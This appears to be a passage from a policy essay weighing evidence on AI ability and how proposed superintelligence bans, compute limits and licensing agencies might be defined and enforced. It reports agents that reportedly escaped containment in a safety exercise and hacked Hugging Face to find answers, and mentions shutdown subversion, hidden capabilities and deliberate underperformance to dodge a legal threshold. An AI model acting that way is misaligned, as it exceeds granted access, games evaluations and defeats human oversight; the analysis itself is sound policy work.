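Landgrebe and Smith distrust the benchmarks that companies cite as evidence of general ability. Their main example is SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems on which the best models scored about 80%. In February 2026, OpenAI announced it would stop reporting results on it. Its staff had examined 138 problems that a strong model kept failing and found serious flaws in 82 of them (59.4%). Some tests rejected correct solutions. Models from several companies could also reproduce some official solutions from memory,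 which suggests they had seen them in training.

The 59.4% figure applies only to problems the model kept failing, so it doesn't mean that most of the benchmark was broken. Memorised solutions also raise a model's score, while tests that reject correct answers lower it. Landgrebe and Smith also compare results on SWE-bench Pro, a newer benchmark whose designers tried to limit contamination, partly by including private code. When it was released, leading models scored about 23% on its public problems, while comparable models scored more than 70% on the older benchmark. Landgrebe and Smith acknowledge that the newer problems are also longer and harder, so contamination explains only part of the gap.

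Other tests have other weaknesses. When researchers hid a wrong option from a multiple-choice question, some commercial models could guess it, which is hard to explain unless the question was in their training data. AI judges tend to rate longer answers higher. On Chatbot Arena, where the public votes for the better of two answers, some companies privately tested many versions of a model and published only the best result. If ten versions are equally good and their scores vary by chance, the highest score will typically be about 1.5 standard deviations above the average.

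Contamination could also inflate the general factor. Training a model on more of the web would probably expose it to more answers to every public test, which would raise its scores on all of them even if its abilities hadn't improved.

Landgrebe and Smith say that flawed benchmarks weaken the case for general intelligence in machines but don't show that it is impossible. They also say that models still make measurable but more modest progress on tests designed to resist contamination.

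The computer-checked proofs avoid most of these problems. The answers couldn't have leaked because none existed yet. Length and confident wording don't affect a proof checker's result, and it can't reject a correct solution for differing from an expected one. A mistake in the formal statement of a theorem could still mislead everyone, so the people who checked the Riemann proof examined the statement separately.

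However, a checked proof doesn't show how many attempts failed. In August, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) noted that OpenAI had published ten solutions costing less than $2,000 each, without saying how many other problems it had spent that money on and failed to solve. The newsletter Understanding AI guessed at the time that the success rate was at most 1–5%. It also reported that AI had solved only 3 of the 50 problems in a public collection of open questions, mostly less interesting ones. Djbinder's later count is more informative because it starts from a list of the most discussed problems rather than a company's successes. About two-thirds of the top 100 were still unsolved by AI.

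### Uneven ability

AI systems' abilities are much more uneven than people's. People who are brilliant at mathematics can usually also hold a conversation or plan a holiday. Models that could help prove the Riemann hypothesis were from the same generation as those that failed to design useful new tests of AI in METR's November study.

Long jobs remain difficult too. Even the best public models in that study failed about half the time on software tasks that take a skilled person 27 hours. Landgrebe and Smith add that AI-written code often ignores how the rest of a system works, and they blame such code for outages at Amazon in March 2026. They also say that language models are very effective at programming when people carefully review the results. A superintelligent programmer would, by definition, need less review, so the need for careful review is a fair reason to think that AI hadn't reached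 that level.

It is also uncertain how well AI systems understand people. Bakshi (2026), in *What General Intelligence Requires*, describes research in which GPT-4 models did at least as well as people on most tests of working out what somebody else believes. Other researchers reworded the questions and found that models did much worse. Bakshi considers the matter unresolved. Most of this evidence concerns models that were old by late 2026.

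The benchmarks in the factor studies don't include physical work, and robots still trail people at most of it. A superintelligent machine wouldn't need physical skill, but it would have to be reliably better than the best people at almost every kind of mental work, including work where nobody can check the answer quickly. As of December 2026, no public evidence showed that any AI system had reached that level.

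Gaps in AI systems' abilities don't always last. Djbinder recalls that a few years earlier people mocked the leading models for being unable to multiply reliably. In August 2026, Willison tested a model on a range of long multiplications, and it got 167 out of 169 right on the first attempt.

### How the sceptics' predictions have fared

Few sceptics have given a date by which their predictions should come true. A claim that machines will never do something can be proved wrong but never confirmed. For example, the first edition of Landgrebe and Smith's book came out in 2022, a few months before ChatGPT. It has chapters arguing that machines will not master language or social interaction, but they set no deadline.

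| Source | Prediction | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Kelly, 2017 | No single entity will do everything better than people | Correct so far |
| *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, first edition, 2022 | Machines will not master human language | Looks wrong for ordinary writing and conversation, though "master" has no agreed test |
| The same book, 2022 | Machines will not master social interaction | Unresolved |
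| Van Rooij and colleagues, 2024 | AI built in the next few decades will be wrong in exponentially many situations | Hard to test, since nobody can try that many situations |
| Bakshi, July 2026 | Scaling up current methods won't be enough to produce AGI | Unresolved |
| Landgrebe and Smith, October 2026 | Machines won't cope with sequences absent from their training | Wrong in mathematics, unresolved in settings that keep changing |
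| Erdil, November 2026 | About an 80% chance that no intelligence explosion produces AI better than any human expert before 2029 | Due at the start of 2029 |

Sceptics' predictions have held up worst when they named a specific thing that machines couldn't do, and better when they said that no machine would do everything, partly because the broader predictions are harder to refute. A single success disproves "AI can't solve open problems", but a machine would have to beat people at nearly every task to disprove Kelly's claim.

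Informal expectations have also dated quickly. Aaronson writes in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors* (2026) that twenty years earlier, even sceptical computer scientists would have agreed that the time to panic was when AI solved a Millennium Problem, one of seven mathematical questions, including the Riemann hypothesis, that each carry a $1 million prize. Aaronson's *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) recounts that a dinner guest asked him, the evening before Alpöge's announcement, whether a proof by AI was still several years away.

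People who expect superintelligence have a poor forecasting record too. Good and Yudkowsky each once gave a date for its arrival, and both dates have passed. Bakshi's approach is better than most on either side because, besides the general claim in the table, the paper contains five predictions, each with a named family of benchmarks and a result that would prove it wrong.

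## Whether superintelligence can be defined well enough to ban

Kaplan asked exactly what Miotti's treaty would ban, since no clear test separates current systems from superintelligent ones. Two US senators had already written a definition of superintelligence into a bill, and Sanders and Casar published several more soon after he asked.

An outcome ban is a law that forbids building or deploying a system with a stated level of ability. Such a law is hard to apply if inspectors can't tell whether a finished system has reached that level. They may also be unable to predict whether an unfinished project will reach it, which is one reason some people prefer a proxy ban. A proxy ban forbids something measurable that is thought to lead to a system like that, such as very large training runs.

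The lack of an exact boundary doesn't by itself rule out defining superintelligence well enough to ban it. Nobody can name the moment when a child becomes an adult, but legislatures set an age of majority and courts apply it. A legal definition has to be usable for deciding which of the systems people actually build are covered, and existing definitions vary a lot in how well they do that.

### What the texts cover

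The preamble to the October 2025 Statement on Superintelligence describes AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks", which is very close to the definition used here. In the press release, Hardin describes AI "capable of outperforming all humans at most cognitive tasks", which is much weaker. On a list of 1,000 tasks, a machine that narrowly beat everyone at 501 would meet the press release's definition but fall far short of the preamble's. The difference has no legal effect, because the signatories asked for a prohibition and left the wording to legislators.

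Sanders and Casar had to define superintelligence, and they worded the definition in different ways on the same day. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, their one-page summary of 3 September 2026, covers any system whose capabilities "match or exceed" human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", and any system that someone could easily modify to reach that level. It also covers systems able to plan and execute "the disempowerment of humanity", for example by "overthrowing or undermining the U.S. government".

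The same day's press release from Sen. Bernie Sanders' office, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, instead covers systems that "surpass human intelligence", that could overthrow governments, or that have dangerous abilities "like subverting shutdown commands". Under the summary, a new federal agency would make developers remove that last ability. A system that resisted being switched off would therefore be illegal under the press release, but its developer could fix it under the summary.

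The lawmakers unveiled the full bill on 23 September. *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) reports that the bill defines superintelligence as a system that beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, or one able to plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) likewise describes a system that "exceeds human cognitive ability". If these reports follow the bill closely, the full version drops "match" and replaces "a broad range" with "most". Both changes would be improvements, because a system that only matches people is AGI, and a broad range of tasks could be a small fraction of all tasks.

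Cappelletti thought the bill was unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress that had struggled to agree on much milder rules for AI. If Congress doesn't pass it by 3 January 2027, when the current term ends, its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal had introduced a narrower definition a year earlier. Under the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, artificial superintelligence has to show, or be easy to modify to show, all three of these characteristics:

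- It can work autonomously and effectively for long stretches in open-ended environments, in pursuit of broad objectives.
- It can match or exceed human cognitive performance across most domains or tasks.
- It can potentially modify its own functions in ways that could plausibly get round human control.

The second item is nearly the same as the definition of "artificial general intelligence" in another Senate bill, S. 2604 (text on the legislation site Bill Sponsor). That bill defines the term as systems with "the potential to match or exceed human intelligence across most cognitive tasks".

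The broadest meaning comes from the White House. Donald Trump told the UN General Assembly on 22 September 2026 that he would call AI "superintelligence" because "artificial" "makes it sound fake", Roll Call reports. A week later, an executive order (Federal Register document 2026-20321) made "Super Intelligence" a synonym for AI. Legal definitions of AI usually include any software that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions towards goals people set, so a film-recommendation service would count as superintelligence under this usage. The order doesn't change the word's meaning in statutes that define it, but a law that banned "superintelligence" without defining it could be read as banning ordinary AI.

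### A leading model under each definition

Leading public models of late 2026, such as Claude Opus 5.5, did better than human experts at some intellectual tasks, but they did worse than people at others and often failed at long tasks.

| Text | Deciding words | Does it cover the model? |
|---|---|---|
| Statement on Superintelligence, October 2025 | "significantly" better than all humans at "essentially all" cognitive tasks | No |
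| Hardin's press release | better than all humans at "most" cognitive tasks | Probably not |
| Sanders and Casar's summary, 3 September 2026 | "match or exceed" humans across "a broad range" of tasks | Yes, on the natural reading |
| Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, 3 September 2026 | "surpass human intelligence" | No answer |
| The full bill, as Stan describes it | beats human performance in most domains or tasks | No answer until somebody says which humans |
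| The same bill's other definition | able to plan and carry out humanity's destruction or disempowerment | Apparently not, but there is no safe test |
| Hawley and Blumenthal's bill, 2025 | all three characteristics | No answer |
| Executive order, 29 September 2026 | "Super Intelligence" means AI | Yes, like every other AI |

Most of the unanswered questions come from the word "human", which doesn't specify whose performance counts. Suppose that on a list of 1,000 tasks, a model beats the average adult at 900, a typical professional in the relevant field at 600, and the best person in the world at 200. It exceeds human performance at most tasks if the standard is the average adult or the typical professional, but not if it is the best person. Under the bill as Stan describes it, a company could be committing a serious crime or doing nothing wrong, depending on which standard a court chose.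 The Statement and Hardin's press release avoid this problem by using the phrase "all humans".

The September summary has the opposite problem. Language models have for years matched ordinary people at writing, translating, summarising and answering exam questions, which is surely a broad range of tasks. A ban based on the summary's literal wording would therefore outlaw products that more than a billion people use, which most supporters of a ban probably don't want.

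Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) similarly charges that AI already in use has the traits the bill would ban "by its sponsors' own account". The sponsors' press release gives this charge some support. It describes more than 1,000 OpenAI agents that reached the internet without permission and worked together to break the company's restrictions. According to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026), the agents had escaped containment during a safety exercise and hacked the AI company Hugging Face to find answers to their assignment. The agents therefore had some ability to get around human control, which supports Reason's charge if that ability is enough for a ban. The charge is weaker against a definition that requires a machine to outperform people at most tasks.

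The disempowerment test depends much less on lists of tasks and directly targets what campaigners fear. Hacking one company falls far short of overpowering humanity, so a leading model apparently fails the test. But only the catastrophe itself would conclusively show that a system can pass, so regulators would have to infer the answer from smaller tests, and people already disagree about what those show. The summary's phrase "undermining the U.S. government" adds to the uncertainty, because a program that writes persuasive propaganda might count as doing that.

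Hawley and Blumenthal's definition is just as uncertain in borderline cases. It doesn't specify how long "long stretches of time" are, and its third characteristic requires only that an AI can "potentially" do something that "could plausibly" defeat oversight. This matters little, though, because their bill doesn't forbid superintelligence. It would require developers of very large models to take part in a federal testing programme, and would fine them at least $1 million a day if they refused. Those duties depend on how much computing power the developer used. The definition of superintelligence only determines what the programme's staff must study and report to Congress, so a dispute over whether a system met it wouldn't make anyone a criminal.

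### Why courts tolerate blurred edges

Under Sanders and Casar's bill, violations could bring up to 20 years in prison, so a US court would examine the definition closely. The US Constitution bars the government from taking away anyone's liberty without due process of law. Courts have long held that a criminal statute violates this guarantee, and is "void for vagueness", if ordinary people can't tell what it forbids or if it is so loose that police and prosecutors can apply it however they like.

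In *Connally v. General Construction Co.* (1926), the Supreme Court struck down as too vague an Oklahoma law that required contractors to pay at least the "current rate" of wages in the "locality". Workers doing the same job earned different amounts, and the law didn't say where a locality ended.

But courts have upheld many laws whose limits are uncertain. Federal safety rules once told drivers carrying explosives or inflammable liquids to avoid tunnels and crowded streets "so far as practicable". A trucking company sent a load of carbon bisulphide through the Holland Tunnel, where it exploded. The company argued that nobody could know what "practicable" required. In *Boyce Motor Lines v. United States* (1952), the Supreme Court let the prosecution go ahead. It reasoned that few words are as precise as mathematical symbols, and that someone who deliberately goes very close to forbidden conduct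 takes the risk of crossing the line. The government also had to prove that the company broke the rule knowingly.

Later cases add two more reasons to tolerate vague laws. In *Village of Hoffman Estates v. Flipside* (1982), the court accepted more vagueness in rules for businesses, because businesses can plan ahead and often ask the regulator what a rule means. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), it held that people whose conduct a law clearly covers can't challenge the law on the grounds that it would be unclear for someone else.

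These precedents would help a well-drafted ban. A few large, well-advised companies build the most advanced AI, and many of them have announced that superintelligence is their goal. A company that built a machine far better than every human expert at every task on any sensible list would have little basis for arguing that the law was unclear about machines only slightly better than experts. Cases involving systems near the boundary would be harder to prosecute, and requiring proof that the developer knew what the system could do would protect many developers who made honest mistakes.

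Some of the proposed wording would still risk being struck down as vague. In *Johnson v. United States* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down part of a sentencing law that gave extra prison time to people with earlier convictions for crimes involving "a serious potential risk of physical injury". Judges had to imagine how someone would ordinarily commit that type of crime and estimate how dangerous that would be, rather than look at what the person had actually done. The court made clear that juries can judge the risk of real conduct. A definition based on a system's test performance also concerns something real, but deciding whether a system could "easily be modified" to reach human level, or could disempower humanity if it tried, requires more imagination. A defence lawyer would certainly cite *Johnson*, though judges might distinguish the cases because expert witnesses can at least examine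 the machine.

The doctrine is also specifically American. A treaty like Miotti's would depend on governments being able to agree that someone had broken it, and a government with a lot to gain from a different reading would have a strong reason to argue for one.

### Limits on computing power

Testers can measure what a system does only once it exists, so even a perfectly clear outcome ban can't be checked until the developer has already built what the law was meant to prevent. A limit on training compute applies earlier, and anyone with the records can work out whether a project exceeds it.

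For ordinary language models, a good approximation is

*C* ≈ 6 × *N* × *D*,

where *C* is the training compute in FLOP, *N* is the number of adjustable parameters in the network and *D* is the number of tokens in the training data. A model with 70 billion parameters trained on 2.4 trillion tokens therefore takes

6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × (2.4 × 10¹²) ≈ 10²⁴ FLOP.

A draft international agreement that researchers at MIRI published in November 2025 would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and monitor those above 10²². The pause in Sanders and Casar's bill applies from 10²⁵, according to Stan, and Hawley and Blumenthal's testing duties begin above 10²⁶. A thousand of Nvidia's H100 chips, each doing about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in a month, 10²⁵ in about ten months, and 10²⁶ in eight years.

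Under the MIRI researchers' draft, any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s would have to be in a facility that inspectors can monitor, so the draft doesn't rely on companies to count honestly. At the same rate of work, a secret project with 16 H100s would need about five years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP.

A number like this largely solves the vagueness problem, but it measures the computation used to train a system rather than what the system can do. Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model, released in 2024, has 405 billion parameters and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens, which took roughly 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. That is above two of the three limits, and nobody considers the model superintelligent. ESM3, a 2024 protein model that can't hold a conversation, took about 1.07 × 10²⁴ FLOP by its developers' count, so it would exceed MIRI's limit unless officials exempted it.

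Limits on training compute also miss some ways of gaining capability. Engineers keep finding ways to train equally good models with less compute. If the amount needed fell threefold every year, then after four years a developer could use 10²⁴ FLOP to train a model as good as one that had once taken 8.1 × 10²⁵. Developers can also train a small model on a larger one's answers, which gives the small model some of the larger one's ability with relatively little compute. And a training limit doesn't restrict how many copies of a finished model a company runs, or how long each copy works on a problem. Bostrom's collective superintelligence could in principle consist entirely of models that were legal to train.

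MIRI's researchers anticipated some of this. They would restrict research into more efficient training and let a technical body revise the limits. Hawley and Blumenthal would let the Secretary of Energy propose a new threshold, but Congress would have to approve it by joint resolution. That keeps elected politicians in charge of a rule with large penalties, but developers could easily make the old threshold obsolete before Congress agreed on a new one.

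A low compute limit would stop many harmless projects, while a high one would work only if nobody finds a way to build superintelligence with less compute than it allows. Since nobody knows how much compute superintelligence would take, I can't see how anyone could choose the limit by calculation alone. The choice also depends on how the people making it weigh stopping harmless projects against failing to stop superintelligence.

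### An agency that judges abilities

Sanders and Casar would also rely on officials' judgement. Roll Call reports that developers would have to submit plans to a new Department of Artificial Intelligence before they start, and get its final approval before releasing a system publicly. An expert board would advise the department. According to Stan, any company that builds or sells advanced AI would eventually need a charter from the department.

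This has a legal advantage over a bare prohibition, because a company that can ask the department for a ruling before it spends any money has much less reason to complain of unfair surprise. Officials can also look at what a system does, so they could approve a large protein model and refuse a smaller model that is good at breaking into computers. The theorem that no program can judge every possible program doesn't prevent this, because officials only have to judge the systems in front of them.

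They would still need to know what to look for. Casar told reporters that the bill bans systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", which include the capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, or to modify their own functions. But Stan, citing the official summary, describes self-modification as a warning sign. These characteristics are sensible warning signs, but a ban based on them would cover a poker program that bluffs, and perhaps any coding assistant that can edit its own settings.

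An agency can also miss dangerous systems. It may run the wrong tests, or a developer may add tools after approval that make a safe model much more capable. The system might also hide what it can do. Hawley and Blumenthal list "hiding its true capabilities and objectives" as a form of scheming that testers should look for. Officials who depend on companies for information and expertise may come to share the companies' view of what is safe.

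People can favour an AI agency without favouring the rest of the plan. The AI researcher Gary Marcus recommended one to the US Senate in 2023. In *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Marcus (2026) accepts that a temporary pause of several years may be necessary, but thinks a permanent ban imposed by one country goes too far. An agency would suit that position because it could revise its decisions as evidence arrives. Campaigners may see this flexibility as a weakness, because a future government could appoint officials who approve everything.

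### Limits without a number

On 30 November 2026, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman argued for limits on "how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people". They also wrote that it is imperative to keep building smarter AI. Downes (2026) quotes their two principles, that these limits should be "evolving" and that developers should have to show their safeguards are sufficient before crossing each successive capability threshold.

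Altman and Brockman evidently think that people can compare a machine's intelligence with a human's, or the limit would have no meaning. They propose restricting how far superintelligence gets ahead of people, not banning it, and such a restriction assumes that somebody builds it. Altman added in a post on X that the limits could rise as confidence in safety measures increases and as human capabilities grow, according to *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026).

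Neither principle contains a number. Downes reports that the essay refers to perplexity as a way to measure progress. Perplexity normally describes how well a language model predicts text. If the model gives the correct tokens the probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, its perplexity is

exp(−(1/*n*) × Σ ln *p*ᵢ).

A model that gives every correct token a probability of 1/8 has a perplexity of 8, and one that gives each a probability of 1/4 has a perplexity of 4. Lower perplexity means better prediction. Perplexity can rank similar models on the same text, but it doesn't show how they compare with people. That comparison would first require establishing which abilities go with which perplexity, and further training can make a model better at a job without making it better at predicting ordinary text.

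Downes calls the proposal a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That criticism is fair if the companies set the thresholds and judge the safeguards themselves, but too harsh if an independent agency does both. A rule that stops a company until it has satisfied the agency is a real limit, even if the rule doesn't specify a number.

On the same day, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a "speed limit" on AI development. Landymore reports that Anthropic will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones. That commitment is voluntary and fairly small, but it does not use the word "superintelligence", and an outsider with access to the company's records could check it.

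### The concept and the drafting

The worst flaws in these texts come from their wording, not from the idea of superintelligence. "Match" covers machines that are no better than people, "a broad range" covers machines that are worse than people at most things, and "human" leaves open which humans. A careful drafter could fix all of these flaws quickly.

A law could, for example, ban any system that beats the best available experts by a stated margin on at least 95% of a published list of tasks. A company could then tell whether a finished system was legal. The list, the margin and the 95% threshold would be somewhat arbitrary, but so are speed limits. The law's choice of list would matter mainly for systems that meet the threshold on some reasonable lists and not others.

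A precise rule would be easier to cheat. If the list had 1,000 tasks, a developer could keep a system legal by training it to fail 51 of them, then restore those abilities later. An agency with some discretion could refuse to accept that, so legislators have a reason to leave part of the definition open even though they could make it exact.

The remaining part of Kaplan's objection is that it is hard to know in advance which projects will lead to superintelligence. A better definition can't remove this difficulty, because it comes from ignorance about how AI develops. Even if everyone agreed on what superintelligence was, governments would still need a compute limit, an agency or something similar to stop it before it existed, and they would sometimes stop the wrong projects.

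## What a ban would do if superintelligence is impossible

If the sceptics are right and nobody can ever build a superintelligent machine, a law that forbids only superintelligence would seem to take nothing away from anyone, much like a ban on travelling faster than light.

If superintelligence can't exist, people who oppose a ban mainly for that reason have little to fear from the ban, which weakens their objection. But this argument applies only to a pure outcome ban, which forbids the finished system and leaves everything else legal, and even then it has gaps.

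### Mistakes and caution

If superintelligence is impossible, no one could break a ban that covers only superintelligence. But if the statute's definition also covers AI that merely matches people, as the September summary of Sanders and Casar's bill does, a company could break the law without building a superintelligence.

Courts also have to avoid mistakes, because they can convict people of a crime that nobody could commit. Witchcraft was a crime in English law from 1563 to 1736, and historians usually estimate that the courts hanged about 500 people for it. An AI company would have far better lawyers than people accused of witchcraft did, and judges are more careful about evidence now. But courts would still have to rely on tests of what a system can do, and some well-known tests of AI have turned out to be badly flawed.

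Even a small risk of a mistake can change what companies do. Sanders and Casar's summary proposes a "corporate death penalty", which presumably means dissolving the company. Suppose a company is worth $500 billion, and its lawyers see a 1% chance that a court would wrongly rule that its next model is superintelligent. Releasing the model then has an expected cost of

0.01 × $500 billion = $5 billion,

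so the company would drop any model that it expected to earn less than that. The public would lose a legal and possibly useful product because of a law that nobody could break.

Something similar happened with alchemy. In 1404, England made it a felony to "multiply" gold or silver, meaning to make more of it by alchemy, which nobody could do at the time. Parliament repealed the law in 1689, after the chemist Robert Boyle pressed for repeal. According to the repealing Act, people skilled in refining metals had been afraid to work in England and had taken their trade abroad.

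A clear definition and a way to get a ruling in advance would reduce this harm. With both in place, the harmlessness argument would be nearly right about a pure outcome ban, but few real proposals are that narrow.

### Trying to do the impossible

Legislators can also punish attempts to break a ban. Sanders and Casar propose penalties for anyone who "attempts to violate or circumvent" their prohibitions, including up to 20 years in prison, which they compare to the existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. The word "attempts" matters because under US federal law, trying to commit a crime is an offence only if a statute says so.

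Criminal law often punishes people for attempting what can't be done. The leading English case is *R v Shivpuri* (1986). Customs officers caught Pyare Shivpuri with a package that he admitted he had thought contained heroin or cannabis. Tests showed that it was snuff or some similar harmless plant material, but the House of Lords upheld his conviction for attempting to deal in illegal drugs. Under the Criminal Attempts Act 1981, a person can be guilty of an attempt even if the facts make the full crime impossible.

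The Model Penal Code, which the American Law Institute published in 1962 as a template for state legislatures, leads to the same result. Under section 5.01, a person who purposely takes a "substantial step" towards a crime is guilty of an attempt, and whether the step counts is judged "under the circumstances as he believes them to be". Most federal courts use a similar test.

An engineer who starts a huge training run expecting it to produce a superintelligence could be guilty of an attempt, because the run would be a substantial step towards the crime if that belief were true. A colleague who works on the same run but expects only a better chatbot doesn't have that purpose and should be acquitted. The law would therefore treat two people differently for the same work because they expected different results. Companies that have announced superintelligence as their goal have already given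 prosecutors some evidence of their purpose. They would presumably stop announcing it, so the public would know less about what they were trying to do.

One objection is that Shivpuri's case was different because heroin exists, and his package could easily have contained some. Someone who tries to build an impossible machine is more like a person who sticks pins in a doll to kill an enemy. Under Section 5.05 of the Code, if the conduct is so "inherently unlikely" to succeed that neither it nor the defendant is a public danger, the court must impose a lighter sentence and in extreme cases may dismiss the charge.

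AI developers shouldn't rely on that provision. To apply it, a judge would have to find that superintelligence is impossible, or nearly so, after Congress had passed a law assuming the opposite. Unlike sticking pins in a doll, a failed attempt to build superintelligence might also be dangerous, because it could produce a system that was very good at breaking into computers.

The comparison with the doll also fits some sceptical views better than others. If superintelligence is only practically impossible, no law of nature prevents the crime and the defendant just can't manage it, which is closer to Shivpuri's position. If the concept is incoherent, prosecutors would struggle to describe what the defendant had tried to do, because the word "superintelligence" would have no meaning.

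### Laws against pretending, and laws against chemtrails

Parliament took a different approach to magic in the Witchcraft Act 1735. It abolished the crime of witchcraft and made it an offence to pretend to practise witchcraft or to tell fortunes, with up to a year in prison. Prosecutors no longer had to prove that anyone had magical powers. In 1944 a court used the Act to jail Helen Duncan for nine months. She was a medium who claimed to make the spirits of the dead appear.

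Someone who is sure that superintelligence is impossible might favour a law like this one, against raising money by pretending to have superintelligence or to be close to it. Fraud law already prohibits some of this. In March 2024, for example, two investment advisers agreed to pay the US Securities and Exchange Commission a total of $400,000 over false claims about their use of AI. But such a law would apply to few AI executives, because most of them seem to believe what they say. Spiritualists made a similar point about mediums, and in 1951 Parliament replaced the 1735 Act with a law that required an intent to deceive.

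Recent American laws about the weather show how a ban can cover more than the imaginary thing that prompted it. The white trails behind aircraft are condensed water, but some people believe they are "chemtrails", chemicals sprayed in secret. When Shearer and colleagues surveyed 77 atmospheric scientists and geochemists in 2016, 76 reported no evidence of a secret spraying programme.

Partly in response to this belief, Tennessee in 2024 and Florida in 2025 banned releasing substances into the air to change the weather. Tennessee's law forbids releasing substances to affect "temperature, weather, or the intensity of the sunlight". A law against secret spraying programmes alone would have affected nobody, but this wording also covers cloud seeding, a real technique in which aircraft or ground stations release particles such as silver iodide to produce more rain or snow. The US Government Accountability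 Office reported in 2024 that nine states were using cloud seeding, and that estimates of the extra rain and snow in studies ranged from 0% to 20%.

Florida used to license weather modification, but it abolished the licences and made the work a felony, punishable by up to five years in prison. Its airports must also report to the state every month on any aircraft equipped for weather modification. Florida gets plenty of rain, so the ban probably stopped little cloud seeding there. The same law would do much more harm in Utah, which uses cloud seeding to increase the snow that supplies its reservoirs.

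### Limits on chips, research and buildings

People can break a proxy ban, as they can the Florida law, whether or not the thing its supporters fear exists. A company can exceed a limit on training compute, and to comply it must give up larger training runs, even if those runs could never lead to superintelligence.

| Kind of rule | Can anyone break it if superintelligence is impossible? | Main cost |
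|---|---|---|
| Pure outcome ban | No | Mistaken convictions, and excessive caution |
| Ban on attempts | Yes, by trying | Punishing people whose projects were bound to fail |
| Ban on "precursor" abilities | Yes | Useful AI that has those abilities |
| Limit on training compute | Yes | Better models that nobody may train |
| Restrictions on AI research | Yes | Slower progress towards better and cheaper AI |
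| Moratorium on data centres | Yes | Less computing power for every purpose |

Sanders and Casar's bill combines several of these. Reason reports that it would forbid anyone to develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with at least one of six "superintelligence precursor" characteristics. One is the capacity to automate AI research or greatly accelerate it. The bill defines a precursor as a characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence, so a defence lawyer might argue that nothing could lead to something impossible and the clause therefore covers nothing. A judge would more likely decide that Congress had settled what counts as a precursor by listing the six. The penalties also cover reckless violations, and a developer could easily be reckless about whether a model speeds up research, even if superintelligence is impossible.

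In November 2026, Casar also suggested a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, in which AI designs better AI. That would be a proxy ban too. Even if AI can never improve itself to the point of superintelligence, it can still make smaller improvements, and people would lose any benefits from them.

The most detailed defence of a proxy ban is the draft treaty by the MIRI researchers Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. It would restrict AI research as well as limit compute. Inspectors would have access to the chips and would check that medium-sized training runs used only approved methods. Governments would also interview researchers. Scher and colleagues think only thousands or tens of thousands of them have the relevant skills. The halt might last for decades.

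*Why a research ban?* (If Anyone Builds It), written to accompany a 2025 book on the dangers of superintelligence, proposes making it illegal to publish clever new AI algorithms. It predicts that this would deter perhaps 99.9% of people and that police and intelligence agencies could deal with the rest.

Both defences depend heavily on superintelligence being possible. Scher and colleagues call restricting research "normally a bad idea" and say they aren't excited about it. They consider it necessary because better algorithms keep reducing the compute needed for training. Without a research ban, the compute limit would have to keep falling, and governments might eventually have to monitor home computers.

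If superintelligence is impossible, that falling cost is good news. A research ban that stopped this progress would leave hospitals, schools and small companies paying far more than necessary for the same AI, without making anyone safer from superintelligence.

The draft limits some of the damage. People could go on using existing AI, and Scher and colleagues would exempt specialised uses such as self-driving cars. This exemption matters because self-driving vehicles are Kaplan's main example of what AI can do for people. Kaplan says they could prevent 80–90% of the social and economic cost of road accidents, which kill over a million people a year. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the treaty would give up useful AI capabilities, impose costs on industry and financial markets, and create some risk of authoritarian abuse. They accept these drawbacks because they think racing towards superintelligence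 is worse, but that reason doesn't apply if superintelligence is impossible.

A temporary halt would also have no obvious end. Scher and colleagues suggest lifting it when, among other things, researchers agree that their methods for keeping superintelligence safe will work. The Future of Life Institute's statement likewise requires a consensus that development "will be done safely". If superintelligence can't be built, nobody can honestly agree to that. Governments could still lift the halt if they became convinced that superintelligence was impossible. But decades without superintelligence wouldn't convince them, because a working ban would have the same result even if superintelligence were possible.

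Kaplan, writing in Persuasion, objects to watching for large data centres because a building that might be training AI could equally be mining bitcoin, streaming films or running Zoom meetings. He compares this to assuming that every speedboat off South America is carrying drugs. His objection is a good one against counting buildings in satellite photographs, but it is weaker against the MIRI draft, which would track specialised AI chips and check what they are used for. Most films and video calls don't need thousands of those chips, though many legal AI products do.

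His objection applies best to the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), which Sanders introduced in March. It would stop the construction of new data centres until Congress passed a law to protect the public from AI. Miotti's organisation, ControlAI, campaigns against superintelligence but opposes that approach. In *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation?*, it warns that giving up the scientific and economic benefits of AI would also weaken the United States militarily and diplomatically. Its examples of those benefits include AlphaFold's contributions to biology and the use of AI agents in mathematics.

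### Dangers short of superintelligence

Even if superintelligence is impossible, a ban might prevent other harms from AI. Scher and colleagues think most of the large-scale risks from advanced AI come from its use as a powerful tool. For example, rapid automation could destabilise economies, criminals could use AI to develop biological weapons, and a country might strike first if AI weakened nuclear deterrence. None of these risks requires a machine that greatly outperforms the best people at nearly everything. The researchers add that a halt would reduce several of them, so people who don't fear an AI takeover might still support one.

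That is a reasonable argument for limits on training, but not for a pure outcome ban, which would leave all these lesser systems legal.

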